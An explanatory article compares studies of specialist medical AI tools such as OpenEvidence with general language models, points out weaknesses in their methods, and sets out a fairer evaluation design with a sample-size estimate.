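Zhao and colleagues ran a more informative test, independently of both teams. They gave ten systems 1,536 questions in Chinese, at three levels. One level consisted of 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. Every system answered at least 311 of them correctly, so such questions no longer separate the systems. The other two levels required written answers. One used standardised scenarios, which stated a clinical question and supplied the facts needed to answer it, while the other used real-world scenarios, in which the system received a full laboratory report and had to work out what was wrong.

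OpenEvidence came seventh on the standardised scenarios, scoring 0.363 out of 1, and first on the real-world ones, scoring 0.447. Baichuan-M4, the other medical system, came first on the standardised scenarios and second on the real-world ones. A hospital that saw only one test could therefore have ranked OpenEvidence above every general model or below most of them. Longer answers tended to score higher, but OpenEvidence still came first on the real-world scenarios after a correction for length.

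This test also compared systems under unequal conditions. Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other systems through APIs, and they did not test the general models with retrieval. They put each question to each system only once. An LLM judge marked the answers, and they checked its marks against physicians' only on the real-world scenarios, using answers from a single model. They conclude that their results inform the comparison between specialist and general systems but don't resolve it.

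### What physicians and hospitals can conclude

The first study offers some reassurance to a hospital like NYU Langone. When its clinicians ask a general model with web search, the answers are probably no worse than those the specialist tools of early 2026 would have given. The study doesn't show that specialisation is useless, and its authors dropped claims that strong after review.

The second study is good evidence that physicians prefer OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models with little prompting, at least on the questions its users typically ask. Feng and colleagues also say that their results show how much engineering and customisation can improve a system. That is plausible, but the study can't show it, because OpenEvidence's lead could come from a better underlying model.

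The first study, in which the specialist tools lost, also doesn't separate the effect of the wrapper from that of the underlying model. The tools may have lost because their wrappers made a good model's answers worse, or because they used good wrappers around older models. In the first case a hospital should drop the wrapper, and in the second it should ask the vendor to upgrade the model.

Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Graded answers can't provide that evidence, so neither side should cite these two studies as evidence of a benefit to patients.

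### A study that would measure what specialisation adds

The missing comparison runs the same model with and without the specialist product around it. A full version needs four systems. Suppose physicians judged these shares of their answers good enough to use (all invented figures):

| | With a careful medical prompt and web search | Inside the specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's current model | 80% | 86% |
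| The newest general model | 88% | 89% |

Here the specialist product adds six points to its own model's score, but the newest general model scores 88% without the product, compared with 86% for the product as sold. The product's makers could truthfully say that specialisation helps, and a critic could just as truthfully say that general models are better. If the vendor upgraded its model, the product would add only one point. The two June studies could both be right in this way, but neither reports the figures needed to show it.

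If the vendor has also trained the model further on medical material, the study needs to test the original model too. To measure the effect of the library alone, the researchers could replace the library with ordinary web search and keep everything else the same.

Testing a product's underlying models on their own is technically possible, but the vendor would have to cooperate. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of a medical product called Doctorina, used the product's source code to identify its models. OpenAI's o3 runs the agent that plays the doctor, and GPT-5 writes the final recommendations. The researchers compared Doctorina with newer general models, but they could also have tested o3 and GPT-5 on their own. A large hospital could ask a vendor for such a test before signing a contract, and an outside evaluator could keep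 the model's name confidential.

The questions should not all come from one product's users. Researchers could ask physicians to write down each question as it comes up, before choosing where to look for the answer. An easier method is to take equal numbers of questions from users of a hospital's general chatbot and users of a specialist service, and report the results separately. If each kind of system scored higher on its own users' questions, that would explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Part of this test is possible now because the 620 OpenEvidence questions are public. Another team could have physicians score answers to them one at a time, as the NYU Langone study did.

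In a fair comparison, all the systems should answer in the same week, and researchers should properly tune the general models' prompts on questions that aren't in the test. An organisation with no stake in the result should recruit the graders and match them to questions by specialty. The graders should first judge whether each answer is fit to use, then compare pairs of answers to find smaller differences. Some graders should see plain text and others each product's own layout, since a clear layout is part of what a customer gets. A separate group should open the citations and check that they support the claims, which neither study did.

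Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a rough idea of the size. If physicians prefer one answer in about 60% of comparisons and call the rest equal, as they did with OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, detecting a win difference of 10 points takes:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 − 0.1²) / 0.1² ≈ 460 questions

Three main comparisons with two graders for each pair would need about 2,800 ratings. Feng and colleagues got about eight ratings from each physician, so at that rate the study would need about 350 physicians. Paying 60 specialists to grade about 50 pairs each would be easier to organise and would give them enough time to look up claims they doubted.
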